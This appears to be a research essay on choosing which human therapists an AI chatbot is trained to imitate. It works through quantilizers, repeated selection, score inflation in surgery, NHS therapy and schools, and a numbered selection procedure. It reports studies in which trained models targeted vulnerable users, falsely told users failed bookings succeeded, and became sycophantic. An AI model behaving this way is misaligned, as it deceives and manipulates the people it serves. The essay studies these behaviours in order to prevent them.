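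Small samples may be part of the reason. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is fewer than four games. Qin and Springenberg found a similar problem with a simulated robot in a kitchen. The robot scored 62.5 when trained to copy all of one set of demonstrations, but 28.9 when trained to copy only the top 5%. Training it first on a wider set of attempts and then on the top 5% gave a score of 45.6. Discarding most of the data can hurt a model more than the better examples help it, so a developer would do well to train on many therapists before training on the selected ones.

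### The objection from bits of choice

Critics argue that quantilizers are ordinary optimizers with a limit on how much they can express. Selecting the top fraction *q* takes log₂(1/*q*) bits, or about 3.3 bits for the top tenth. The critics claim that a quantilizer that picks from the top 2⁻ⁿ of strategies scores as well as a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in *n* bits, give or take a fixed number of bits.

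The critics argue this in both directions. If the original distribution gives more probability to strategies with short descriptions, any strategy that takes *n* bits to describe has a probability of at least roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so the top 2⁻ⁿ must score about as well as the best such strategy. Conversely, an optimizer could number a long list of strategies drawn at random from that distribution. About one in every 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so a number about *n* bits long is enough to identify one. The critics think a limit on bits provides little safety because a short message, such as an instruction to run a powerful optimizer and follow its advice, can do great harm.

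The critics' argument depends on the original distribution giving a reasonable probability to a command like "run a powerful optimizer". MIRI points out that a quantilizer won't delegate to an optimizer if doing so would be bizarre under its distribution. Among recorded therapists, the probability of such an action is practically zero, and it stays practically zero after 3.3 bits of selection, which can increase it at most tenfold. The selection is only among ways of doing therapy that people already practise.

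I find no answer to the objection, however, once selection is repeated.

Ten rounds of keeping the top tenth amount to about 33 bits of selection, enough to single out one possibility in ten billion. If the model produces the candidates in each round, they don't have to resemble anything a therapist has ever done.

### Inherited habits and incentives

A model can end up manipulating people for two reasons. It may *inherit* the habit from its demonstrators, or it may have an *incentive* because its training would reward any manipulation that works, including kinds no demonstrator used. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the training would change if the model's own clients were unusually easy to manipulate. If it would, the model has an incentive.

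A habit inherited from transcripts can harm a client as badly as one that training rewards, but it is easier to control. A reviewer can find the habit in the transcripts, and removing those transcripts removes most of the problem. If training rewards the behaviour, the model can learn it again even after the developer has removed every example.

### Selecting people or selecting sessions

If the developer selects people or sessions only once, using human records, neither method gives the model an incentive, because the scores were fixed before the model existed. But the two methods amplify different habits.

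Selecting people amplifies whatever distinguishes them from other practitioners. In the earlier example, the manipulators' advantage is one standard deviation in averages over 30 patients, but only about 0.29 standard deviations for a single patient. Keeping the top tenth of therapists raises the manipulators' share from 2% to 7.5%, while keeping the top tenth of individual cases raises it only to 3.2%, because luck has a much larger effect on a single outcome than on an average. Luck also makes skill harder to detect in single cases, so this is only a weak argument for selecting cases.

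The result reverses if every therapist manipulates occasionally. Suppose they all do it in 2% of their cases, and each time it raises the client's score by one standard deviation. Selecting the therapists with the best outcomes leaves the share of manipulated cases at 2%, since no therapist manipulates more than another, but selecting the cases with the best outcomes raises it to 7.5%.

Selecting successful sessions can also create a pattern that no therapist followed. Suppose all therapists use some manipulative tactic in 10% of sessions with all clients. It succeeds in 80% of sessions with very dependent clients and 20% of sessions with others, while ordinary replies succeed in 40% of sessions with either group. Among the successful sessions, the tactic appears in 18% of those with very dependent clients and 5% of those with others. If the model can tell the clients apart, it will learn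 from these sessions to use the tactic more often with very dependent clients, even though the therapists used it equally with both groups. Williams and colleagues saw their model learn to target vulnerable users in this way through reinforcement learning.

Selecting single replies weakens the 1/*q* limit further, because the limit applies to each reply separately and the increases multiply. Suppose a manipulative strategy needs three particular replies in a row, and therapists give each one with a probability of 5%. They then carry out the strategy in about one conversation in 8,000. If selection makes each reply ten times as common, the model carries it out in one conversation in eight, a thousandfold increase. Choosing whole practitioners avoids this, because the limit then applies to everything a practitioner does, taken together.

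### One round or many

A single round of selection leaves the model close to its data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that training only on successes limits how much a model can improve before developers have to sample new outputs from it. Repeating the sampling and filtering removes that limit. In the lever example, the model pulls the better lever 67% of the time after one round, 80% after two and 89% after three, and it approaches 100% with further rounds.

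The same thing happens with manipulation. Suppose a model imitates the chosen practitioners, so 7.5% of its outputs are manipulative. The developer scores the outputs, keeps the top tenth, and trains the model on those. If manipulation still raises scores by one standard deviation, the manipulative share rises to 26% after one round and 65% after two. The table compares this with choosing more strictly in a single round.

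| Selection | Manipulative share | Most the 1/*q* limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Top 10%, once | 7.5% | 20% |
| Top 10%, twice | 26% | 100% |
| Top 10%, three times | 65% | 100% |
| Top 1%, once | 17% | 100% |
| Top 0.1%, once | 29% | 100% |

Two rounds of selection that each keep 10% of candidates leave one in 100, as does a single round that keeps 1%, but the two rounds produce more manipulation. This is because luck varies from round to round, while manipulation raises the score each time. Repeating the selection therefore works like using a larger sample, and favors whatever reliably raises the score.

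The share grows more slowly when the scores are noisier. If the developer scores single conversations and manipulation raises each score by only 0.29 standard deviations, the share takes about eight rounds to reach half. For a company that retrains its model every month, that is about eight months.

Removing the manipulators beforehand only delays the problem. Suppose that after careful review, the model still manipulates in 0.1% of its outputs. One round of selection would raise that to about 0.4%, which may be tolerable, but five rounds would raise it to 56%. Once the developer filters the model's own outputs by their effects, training rewards manipulation that the model had previously only imitated.

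Repeatedly keeping the top scorers is an established optimization technique called the *cross-entropy method*. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) show in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* that when scores are noisy, the method favours options whose best results are especially good instead of maximizing the average result. The provocative reply in the earlier example of selecting single sessions is one such option.

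Developers of language models already use repeated filtering. Qin and Springenberg describe ReST, a family of methods, as repeatedly improving the same lower bound. They also cite Ferbach and colleagues, who interpret models trained on their own curated outputs as optimizing the preferences of the people who curate them.

### Scoring the demonstrators or scoring the model

Repeated selection is dangerous mainly when the developer scores the model's own conduct rather than that of human therapists. A developer could choose a new group of human therapists every year and train a new model on them. The therapists might start trying to raise their scores if they knew about the selection, and the models would learn that from them, but no model would gain by influencing its own clients.

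Scoring the model even once is different, because any manipulative reply it happens to produce can then enter the next training set if it works. *RM-R1* (2025) describes the corresponding difference between filtered imitation and reinforcement learning. Filtered data contain only the high-scoring part of what the original source produced, while reinforcement learning trains a model on both the successes and failures of its own attempts.

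A developer can create this kind of pressure without retraining the model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares changing a model's weights, choosing among its outputs, and rewriting its instructions, and finds that all three can exploit mistakes in a score. In one system, rewriting the instructions raised the pass rate given by an automated judge from 23% to 80%. The new instructions used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no better at identifying defects.

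Choosing among outputs usually means generating several replies and sending the one with the highest predicted score. Picking the best of *n* replies makes no reply more than *n* times as likely as it was before selection, so choosing the best of ten has the same limit as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. Wahi distinguishes this one-off selection from repeated adaptation to a fixed score, and from adaptation while developers keep repairing the score. One-off selection can favour a scorer's mistakes even though nothing in the system represents or aims at them. But if a chatbot selects every reply this way, the limit applies separately to each turn, and the increases multiply over the conversation.

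*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a formula for when choosing among more replies starts to do harm. Let *u* be a reply's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(*u*) be the average true quality of replies at that rank. The expected quality of the best-scoring of N replies is

V = ∫ Q(*u*) N*u*^(N−1) d*u*

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten replies gives a 65% chance of getting one from the top tenth of the score distribution, compared with 10% for a single reply. Choosing from more replies therefore helps as long as true quality keeps rising with the score, but can hurt if quality falls among the highest scores. Clinicians could check for this by reviewing the highest-scoring replies without seeing the scores.

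Ordinary product testing also scores the model. A company that trains eight versions of a therapy chatbot, tries them on clients and releases the one with the best ratings is selecting with *q* = 1/8. Selecting once adds little optimization pressure. If the company builds the next eight versions from the winner and repeats the test every few months, it is optimizing for client ratings, even if each version learned only by imitating therapists.

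## How measured outcomes rise without benefit to the client

The last section's calculations assumed that 2% of practitioners manipulate their clients. Practitioners can also improve their figures in more ordinary ways, and many who do so would not call it manipulation. *Score inflation* is any rise in the measured outcome that does not reflect benefit to the client.

A therapist can inflate her measured outcomes in three ways: by changing which clients count, by changing their answers, or by changing the clients in ways that improve their scores but do not serve them. For example, suppose a client with social anxiety plans to skip his sister's wedding. His therapist could refer him to a colleague before the final questionnaire, so that his score never counts against her. She could talk him into playing down his fear on the form. Or she could encourage him to avoid gatherings altogether,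 so that he would truthfully report less anxiety but lead a more restricted life.

Whether the inflation happens in the recorded sessions also matters to a developer. A model trained on transcripts can copy the coaching and the encouragement to stay at home, but not a referral that the therapist arranged by email, even though the referral also inflates her score.

### Changing which clients count

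The best-known case is heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for surgeons' bypass patients, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania and reported in 1996 that 63% of heart surgeons had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

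David Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after publication. Surgeons in the two states shifted bypass operations toward healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. Eric Peterson and colleagues studied elderly New Yorkers and had more reassuring results. They found no sign that patients increasingly had to leave the state for surgery, and deaths after bypass fell faster in New York than nationally. Better surgery could explain that fall, but healthier patients could also explain part of it.

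Therapy services that publish recovery rates give therapists a similar reason to avoid hard cases. NHS Talking Therapies, the public programme for anxiety and depression in England, counts a client as recovered if their score moves from above a clinical cut-off to below it. In December 2025, 50,951 referrals finished a course of treatment, and 2,381 of those had started below the cut-off. NHS England reports a recovery rate of 48.6%, which is 23,613 of the remaining 48,570.

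The formula leaves out everyone who did not finish a course of treatment, so a service can raise its rate by losing the clients who are doing badly. Nuffield Trust's *Does the NHS Talking Therapies service have an attrition problem?* reports that 47% of those who completed treatment in 2023/24 "reliably recovered", meaning that they crossed the cut-off and improved by more than measurement error would explain. About 1.8 million people had sought help that year, and only 17% of them both completed treatment and reliably recovered. Some of the others will have been unsuitable for the service or changed their minds, so the gap is not in itself evidence of gaming. Therapists told PoliticsHome that the official figures are misleading because of people who drop out without any follow-up.

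A service's recovery rate also depends on where its clients live. Nuffield Trust's *NHS Talking Therapies (IAPT) programme* reports that in 2022/23, 55% of clients from the least deprived tenth of areas recovered, compared with 42% from the most deprived tenth. A service that took half its clients from each group would have a rate of 48.5%, below the national target of 50%. If it instead took 80% from the least deprived group, its rate would rise to 52.4% without any therapist doing better work.

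Therapists can also raise their measured recovery rates by choosing when to end treatment. Suppose a client isn't improving, but ordinary ups and downs put his score below the cut-off in 30% of weeks. If the therapist discharges him on a date fixed in advance, the client has a 30% chance of counting as recovered. If the therapist can end treatment at the first low score within five weeks, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The true figure would be lower, because a client's scores in neighbouring weeks resemble each other, but still above 30%.

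Evidence that addiction services select their clients is mixed. Yujing Shen (2003) found that after Maine tied funding to performance, the share of the most severe cases fell among clients the state paid for, but not among clients with a different funder. A systematic review, *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*, reports a different result in Delaware, which from 2002 rewarded outpatient programmes for filling their places and keeping patients active in treatment. Participation rose even though patients seemed to be getting more severely ill, and a later contract for detoxification also showed no evidence of selection. But Delaware's contracts mostly rewarded attendance and completion, so a service had less to lose by accepting someone unlikely to recover.

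Another review, *Drug treatment service procurement*, found that financial incentives did not lead services to select clients from outside their target group. It also found that paying for results did not improve recovery and was associated with longer waits and fewer completed treatments, though more clients stayed abstinent during treatment. Completion figures should have risen if services had simply been inflating them.

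When a therapist has better measured outcomes because they turn away difficult cases, a developer gains little by choosing that therapist for a model to imitate. The model will have to help whoever opens the app, but its training data will contain few difficult cases.

### Changing the answer

The most careful study of falsified results comes from schools. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago. They used every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a standardized test between 1993 and 2000, in more than 40,000 classes.

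They combined two signs of cheating. One was a large gain in a class's scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, when the pupils sat the test with someone else. If *g*₁ is the class's rank for its gain this year, from 0 to 1, and *g*₂ is the same pupils' rank for their gain next year, the index is

*g*₁² + (1 − *g*₂)²

An average class scores 0.5, and a class that goes from the largest gain to the smallest scores 2. The other sign was a strange pattern of answers, such as half the class giving the same answers to a run of hard questions, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

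In most classes, strange answers and large swings in scores were almost unrelated, but among the classes with the strangest answers, large swings suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that cheating occurred in 4–5% of classes each year. That estimate is probably too low, because their method caught less than 60% of the simulated cases in which they changed six answers for half of a class. It wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher with equally large gains only 2% of the time.

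In spring 2002 the school district let them check their suspicions. It retested more than 100 classes a few weeks after the ordinary test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows how much pupils had gained since the previous spring, as measured by each test.

| Classes | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, first test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
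| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

A developer ranking teachers by the first mathematics test would have seen almost no difference between the suspected cheats and the apparently excellent teachers. On the retest, the suspected cheats' classes were close to the citywide average gain of 16.9, while the apparently excellent teachers' classes kept most of their lead. Large gains therefore often reflected real learning, and the developer could have used the answer sheets to tell which gains to trust, although the apparently excellent group had only 17 classes in each subject.

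According to the Chicago Reporter, an earlier version of the research estimated that cheating explained no more than 10% of the rise in Chicago's average scores. But cheating could matter more to a developer who picks teachers from the top of the ranking. If 4.5% of classes cheat, the 1/*q* limit allows them to make up as much as 45% of the top tenth.

Altering an answer sheet does not show up in a recording of a lesson, so a model trained on recordings of a cheating teacher would copy ordinary teaching. In therapy, the manipulation often takes place in the conversation itself. Elizabeth Cotton, a psychotherapist and researcher at Cardiff Metropolitan University, surveyed 650 workers in NHS Talking Therapies in 2019, and 41% said someone had asked them to manipulate data (British Sociological Association, 2021). Managers had encouraged therapists to coach clients toward positive answers,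 to repeat questionnaires until the result was good, and to fill in forms for clients who had left. One therapist described withholding a questionnaire that showed a client still had an anxiety disorder, so that the discharge would count as a recovery, and said people often came back within weeks.

The survey doesn't show how many therapists did what their managers asked, or how much this changed recovery rates. Workers with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. NHS officials replied that clients' answers are recorded when therapists are not present, according to The Independent's *NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims* (2021). That would prevent a therapist from watching a client fill in the form, but not from talking with the client beforehand about how to fill it in.

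Clients may also overstate their progress without being coached. For *Slaves to the machine*, an article published by BACP, the main association for British counsellors, Gillian Proctor interviewed 15 counsellors in the same programme. All of them spoke of pressure, and she concluded that clients "have to become compliant clients to make the numbers work". Fifteen interviews can't show how common this is, but a client who likes a therapist has an obvious reason to report progress.

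### Changing the client

Inflation is hardest to detect when no score has been falsified. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) reports a possible example from the United States Air Force Academy. The study covered 10,534 students, whom the academy had randomly assigned to instructors in its required courses. All calculus instructors followed the same syllabus and gave the same exam. Each instructor marked one question for every student, so a lenient marker couldn't favour their own class. Students then had to take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering, which let Carrell and West see how each calculus instructor affected later learning.

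An instructor one standard deviation better than average at raising calculus scores raised them by 0.05 standard deviations. Carrell and West found that instructors differed just as much in how well their students did in later courses, but those who ranked higher for calculus scores tended to rank lower for later results (a correlation of −0.68). Students gave higher ratings to instructors who raised calculus scores (0.36) and lower ratings to those whose students did well later (−0.31). The instructor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for calculus scores.

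The −0.68 probably overstates the conflict. Carrell and West's own estimates of how the two effects vary together imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even if the true correlation were zero, a developer would gain nothing in lasting learning by choosing the instructors with the best exam results.

Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Instructors saw the exam in advance, and less experienced ones may have taught closely to it while others covered the ideas more broadly. Consistent with this, senior professors were 0.69 standard deviations worse than lecturers by the calculus measure and 0.70 better by the later measure. Students who found calculus easy may also have learned to study less.

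School results are more encouraging. Chetty and colleagues found that teachers who raised test scores also raised their students' adult earnings. Both findings could be true, because basic reading and arithmetic are useful even if a teacher concentrates on what the test covers, while a calculus student who has practised only the exam's standard problems may struggle in aeronautical engineering.

In therapy, the equivalent of the later course is how a client copes after therapy ends. A client who depends on weekly reassurance may score well at the last session and badly three months later. A client who has stopped applying for jobs may feel calmer at both points, so even a follow-up questionnaire about symptoms would not reveal the harm. The advice that led the client to stop applying, unlike an altered answer sheet, is in the transcript, so a model could learn to give it.

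### What share of an advantage is inflation

A developer can estimate how much inflation selection picks up if it knows how much inflation varies between practitioners. Let *b* be the real benefit a practitioner gives clients compared with an average colleague, and *g* the inflation in the practitioner's scores, also compared with the average. After removing luck, the practitioner's advantage in scores is

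*a* = *b* + *g*

If *b* and *g* are independent and follow normal distributions, the best estimate of *g* for a practitioner with advantage *a* is

*a* × variance of *g* / (variance of *b* + variance of *g*)

The fraction is the same for every practitioner, so it is also the same for any group chosen by score. **Inflation's share of the selected group's advantage equals its share of the variance in scores.**

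Suppose inflation accounts for 30% of the variance between therapists. In the earlier examples, the top tenth had an expected advantage of 0.31 standard deviations, of which about 0.09 would be inflation and 0.22 real benefit. If an average therapist has a true recovery rate of 60%, the top tenth would appear to have a rate of 71%, but their true rate would be about 68%. The 30% is only an illustration, since the share can't be estimated from the surveys of NHS staff.

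Testing the selected therapists on new patients would not reveal the problem, because those who coached their first patients will probably coach the next ones too. Selecting therapists more strictly doesn't change the ratio of benefit to inflation either, because the two grow together.

With inflation at 30%, selection would leave clients worse off than choosing therapists at random only if each point of inflation caused more than about 2.3 points of harm. Inflation can do harm when, for example, a client learns to hide his distress, because he may then go without help he needs.

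The rule underestimates how much of the top scorers' advantage comes from inflation when a few practitioners inflate their scores heavily. Suppose 2% of practitioners add three standard deviations to their scores and the rest add nothing. Inflation then accounts for 15% of the variance but about 25% of the top tenth's advantage, because nearly all the practitioners who inflate their scores reach the top tenth.

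If the practitioners who help clients least also inflate their measured outcomes most, as one reading of the Air Force data suggests, selecting on those outcomes delivers less benefit than the rule predicts. The selected group would be worse than average for clients only if the correlation between benefit and inflation were below −σ_b/σ_g, where σ_b and σ_g are their respective standard deviations. This is possible only if inflation varies more than benefit.

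### Practitioners who know they may be copied

Inflation's share varies because people respond to the consequences attached to a measure. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if too few pupils met national norms in reading, and it soon made some pupils repeat a year if they failed the test. Jacob and Levitt estimated that in classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the repeat-year policy raised it by about 0.65. These increases were large relative to the overall cheating rate of 1.1%, even though the incentives were weak, since the district had not yet closed any elementary school under the probation policy. Classes with above-average pupils, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change.

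If a developer announces that it will pay the therapists with the best recovery rates for their transcripts, every way of inflating those rates becomes more profitable. Outcome records from before anyone planned to copy the practitioners may therefore be more trustworthy than later ones.

Employees may instead hold back their best work. Vercel, a cloud-computing company, had engineers follow its best salesperson for six weeks and document every step, then built an AI agent to do the same work. It cut the sales team from ten people to one person and the agent. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Training AI on top performers creates ‘perverse incentive structure’*, Charlie Hannigan of the University of Southern California argues that employees may not want to do their best if good work trains their replacement, though he did not report that anyone at Vercel had held back. He also warns that the best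 performer overall may be worse than colleagues at some part of the job, and that an agent could repeat the weakness thousands of times before anyone notices.

Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, work out when holding back would pay. In their model, a worker can train an AI "twin" at no direct cost. Let *p* be the chance of a good result when the worker makes an effort alongside the AI, *p*₀ the chance when the AI works alone, and *c* the cost of the worker's effort. The manager sees only the result, so to make effort worthwhile she must pay *c*/(*p* − *p*₀) for a good one. After subtracting the cost of effort, the worker expects to gain

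*p*₀*c*/(*p* − *p*₀)

Suppose *c* is 10, *p* is 0.8 and *p*₀ is 0.4, so the worker gains 10. If training mostly improves what the two achieve together, raising *p* to 0.90 and *p*₀ to 0.42, the worker's gain falls to 8.75 even though the work is better. Effort now makes a bigger difference to the result, so the manager can pay less to encourage it.

If training mostly improves the AI alone, so that *p* rises to 0.85 and *p*₀ to 0.50, the worker's gain would rise to 14.3. But the manager might no longer want the worker. If a good result is worth 60 more to her than a bad one, the worker's effort would add 0.35 × 60, or 21, while the expected pay would be 0.85 × 10/0.35, or about 24. She would do better to use the AI alone. A worker who foresees either outcome has a reason to train the twin less.

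This is theory, and therapists differ from salespeople. Most would not treat clients badly to spoil a dataset, but they could refuse to be recorded or keep their best work out of the notes. The developer might then be left with demonstrators who expect to gain from being selected, including those who are good at inflating their scores.

### Models trained on people's reactions

Human practitioners can inflate their scores, but they have professional standards and are not trained through thousands of rewarded attempts. A model trained directly on users' reactions shows what happens without those limits.

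Williams and colleagues also trained models with simulated users in settings besides therapy. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning the weather at their destination. Mixing in safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up 75% of the training set.

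One early experiment is especially relevant to selecting by outcome. The model was trained only to imitate its own best-rated conversations, over repeated rounds, and never saw bad ones to avoid. It still learned similar harmful behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably.

In those experiments the model could often identify the users who would reward bad advice. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when it can't. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in conversations with simulated users whose emotional reactions served as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from 0% to 50%. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at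 fault.

Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model still distinguished at-fault posters from innocent ones as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with any poster.

Asking the model for honesty gave users almost no protection. In runs with validation-seekers, the model's rate of siding with at-fault posters rose by 11 points when these users asked it to say directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't. When the researchers let the model see each user's goal during training, it mostly flattered the validation-seekers and became stricter with the others, much like the model trained by Williams and colleagues. Standard tests of sycophancy did not detect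 the change.

A developer choosing human therapists by client ratings could run into the same problem. If many clients want validation, therapists who provide it will be rated highly, and a model that imitates them may also validate clients who came for an honest opinion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. Similarly, whether selecting therapists by measured outcomes increases flattery depends on whether flattering therapists are over-represented among those with the best outcomes.

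*PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the models. In conversations with real users, sycophancy on either side encouraged more of it on the other. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic when the user became more so. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how much users flatter models and miss how flattery builds up in real conversations.

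*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot built to engage real users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers considered training it directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings but found the signal too easy to exploit. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the signal rewarded flattery. They rarely gave one to a clarifying question, which made long answers look better than asking what the user meant.

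The twelfth version was over-optimized. The developers' scoring model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50–65%, but a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The developers then set a 65% ceiling on how often a new version's replies could outscore the previous version's, and used the predicted ratings only to help rank candidate replies for the model to imitate. Later versions raised engagement again. Engagement could also rise if a chatbot made users lonelier and more dependent, so these gains don't show that users benefited.

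## A selection procedure, worked through with numbers

Suppose a therapy service gives a developer the transcripts and outcome records of 800 therapists, each with at least 10 patients. Therapists account for 5% of the variation in outcomes, which is typical of ordinary talking therapy. About 2% of the therapists manipulate patients in ways that raise their scores, and nobody knows which ones. To find demonstrators whose patients really do better, the developer takes eight steps in order.

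### Step 1: choose the outcome

The symptom score from the last session is the easiest outcome to get. It is also the easiest to inflate, because the therapist can influence both the answers and the date of the last session. A follow-up three months later, by staff who don't work with the therapist, is much harder to inflate but reaches fewer patients. Later functioning, such as whether a patient has gone back to work, is closest to what therapy is for. It takes the longest to collect, and it needs the most patients because it depends on many things besides the therapist.

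Losing some patients to follow-up reduces the gain from selection only slightly. In the earlier example where inflation made up 30% of the variation between therapists' scores, keeping the top tenth produced a real gain of about 0.22 standard deviations. If independent staff instead collect uninflated answers from only 15 of each therapist's 30 patients, the real gain is about 0.20. The gain is 0.02 smaller, but the developer no longer favours therapists who coach their patients' answers.

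This assumes that the benefit lasts three months and that the patients who reply are typical. Patients who did well may be more likely to reply, so it is better to pick 15 patients at random and keep following up with them than to write to all 30 and accept whichever half responds.

A developer who has a choice of outcome measures should select experts using the independent follow-up and save later functioning for testing the model. If only last-session scores exist, the developer can still use them, but should select less strictly and review more closely.

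### Step 2: set a minimum caseload

Requiring more patients per therapist makes the estimates more accurate but leaves fewer therapists to choose from. Suppose all 800 therapists have at least 10 patients with complete results, 400 have at least 30, and 120 have at least 100. The developer wants 40 demonstrators. The table gives the expected true advantage of the 40 selected under each minimum, assuming each therapist has exactly the minimum number of patients.

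| Minimum | Therapists left | Share kept | Gain if therapist effect is 5% | Gain if it is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 patients | 800 | 5% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 30 patients | 400 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 100 patients | 120 | 33% | 0.22 | 0.10 |

A minimum of 30 patients per practitioner is best in both cases. With a minimum of 10, too many practitioners are selected because of luck, and with a minimum of 100, so few remain that the developer has to take a third of them. The best minimum will differ at another service, but the calculation takes a few minutes and is worth doing before anyone looks at the names.

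Shrinkage already marks down therapists with few patients, but it relies on an estimate of the therapist effect. Setting a minimum number of patients limits the damage if that estimate is too high. The count should include only patients with complete results. If a therapist treated 60 people but has final scores for only 30, the developer should ask what happened to the other 30.

### Step 3: decide how hard to select

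The minimum of 30 leaves 400 therapists, of whom about eight manipulate. The next table shows the results if the developer keeps different shares of the 400. The recovery rates are based on the assumption that 60% of an average therapist's patients recover.

| Therapists kept | Number | True gain (SD) | Recovery rate | Manipulators' share | Manipulators kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but the worst tenth | 360 | 0.03 | 61% | 2.2% | 7.9 |
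| All but the worst quarter | 300 | 0.07 | 63% | 2.5% | 7.6 |
| Top half | 200 | 0.14 | 65% | 3.3% | 6.7 |
| Top quarter | 100 | 0.22 | 68% | 4.9% | 4.9 |
| Top tenth | 40 | 0.31 | 71% | 7.5% | 3.0 |

The figures depend on the assumptions that skill and luck follow normal distributions, every therapist has 30 patients, and the developer has adjusted fairly for case mix. Manipulators are assumed to be as skilled as their colleagues and to raise their average scores by one standard deviation of therapists' averages, or 0.29 patient standard deviations. The gains leave out the effect of manipulators taking places from better therapists, which would lower the figure for the top tenth from 0.31 to 0.30.

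In this example, the top quarter is a good default. It gives more than 70% of the gain from the top tenth, with two and a half times as many therapists to learn from and a smaller share of manipulators. The top tenth makes sense when the pool is large, the outcome is hard to inflate and the reviewers in step 5 are good. If the developer doubts the outcome measure, the top half is safer.

A trained model may also perform worse than the figures in the table. Carey points out that the guarantees for quantilizers, which limit how common selection can make any behaviour, apply when the model imitates the selected distribution exactly. A real model is trained on only a sample of what the chosen people do and copies it imperfectly.

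### Step 4: consider dropping the worst instead

Dropping the worst quarter gives only a third of the gain from keeping the top quarter, but the developer keeps 300 therapists and the manipulators' share hardly changes. Saxon and Barkham calculated that if the weakest therapists were replaced, about 15 more of every 100 of those therapists' patients would recover, which shows that the gain is worthwhile when the weakest therapists are very weak.

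This milder rule makes most sense when the developer trusts the outcome measure to identify bad practice but not to rank good practice. A therapist whose patients keep getting worse probably has a real problem, whereas the difference between the 70th and 95th percentiles may be mostly luck and coaching. The rule also suits a small service better, because the top tenth of 30 therapists is only three people, and the model would copy their mannerisms along with their skill.

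If the lowest-scoring therapists are the ones who take the hardest cases, dropping them would remove most of the model's examples of how to treat very distressed people. The developer should compare patients' starting scores before and after the cut, and keep more therapists with difficult caseloads if too many of them were dropped.

The two rules also work together. A developer can train a model on everyone except the worst quarter, then finish on the top quarter.

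### Step 5: have experts review the work without seeing the results

Suppose the developer keeps the top quarter, which is 100 therapists. Clinicians then read sessions from these therapists, mixed with sessions from therapists who weren't selected. They don't know who was selected or how any patient fared, because a reviewer who knows that a patient recovered will more easily excuse a dubious remark. Most of the sessions should come from early in treatment, since a patient's visible improvement would reveal the outcome. Reviewers should also read some courses of therapy from start to finish, because a tactic that builds up over several sessions can look harmless in each one.

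Blind review can catch a therapist who tells patients how to fill in the questionnaire, encourages them to avoid whatever frightens them, or makes them dependent on reassurance. It will miss anything that happens outside the recording, such as a referral that suits the therapist, and any habit that the whole profession mistakes for good practice. Reviewers may also reject an unfamiliar method that works.

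Reviewers who read a sample of sessions can easily miss rare behaviour. If a therapist manipulates clients in 10% of sessions, and reviewers recognise it whenever they see it, reading 20 sessions gives an 88% chance of finding at least one example. If the therapist does it in 2% of sessions, the chance is only 33%, and a 95% chance would take about 150 sessions. Even reading 20 sessions from each of 100 therapists, at an hour per session, would take one person a year.

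How selective the developer is should depend on the quality of the review. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 5% of honest therapists. To bring the manipulators' share back down to 2%, they must catch 44% of the manipulators in the top half, 63% of those in the top quarter, or 76% of those in the top tenth. If they catch 80% in the top quarter, they remove four of the five manipulators, leaving one manipulator and about 90 honest therapists.

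Reviewers should spend extra time on the very highest scorers. If manipulation raised scores by three standard deviations instead of one, manipulators would make up about 19% of the top tenth but 69% of the top fiftieth.

### Estimating skill without outcomes

Some machine-learning methods estimate each demonstrator's skill from the demonstrations alone. If these methods worked for therapists, a developer would not need data on client outcomes.

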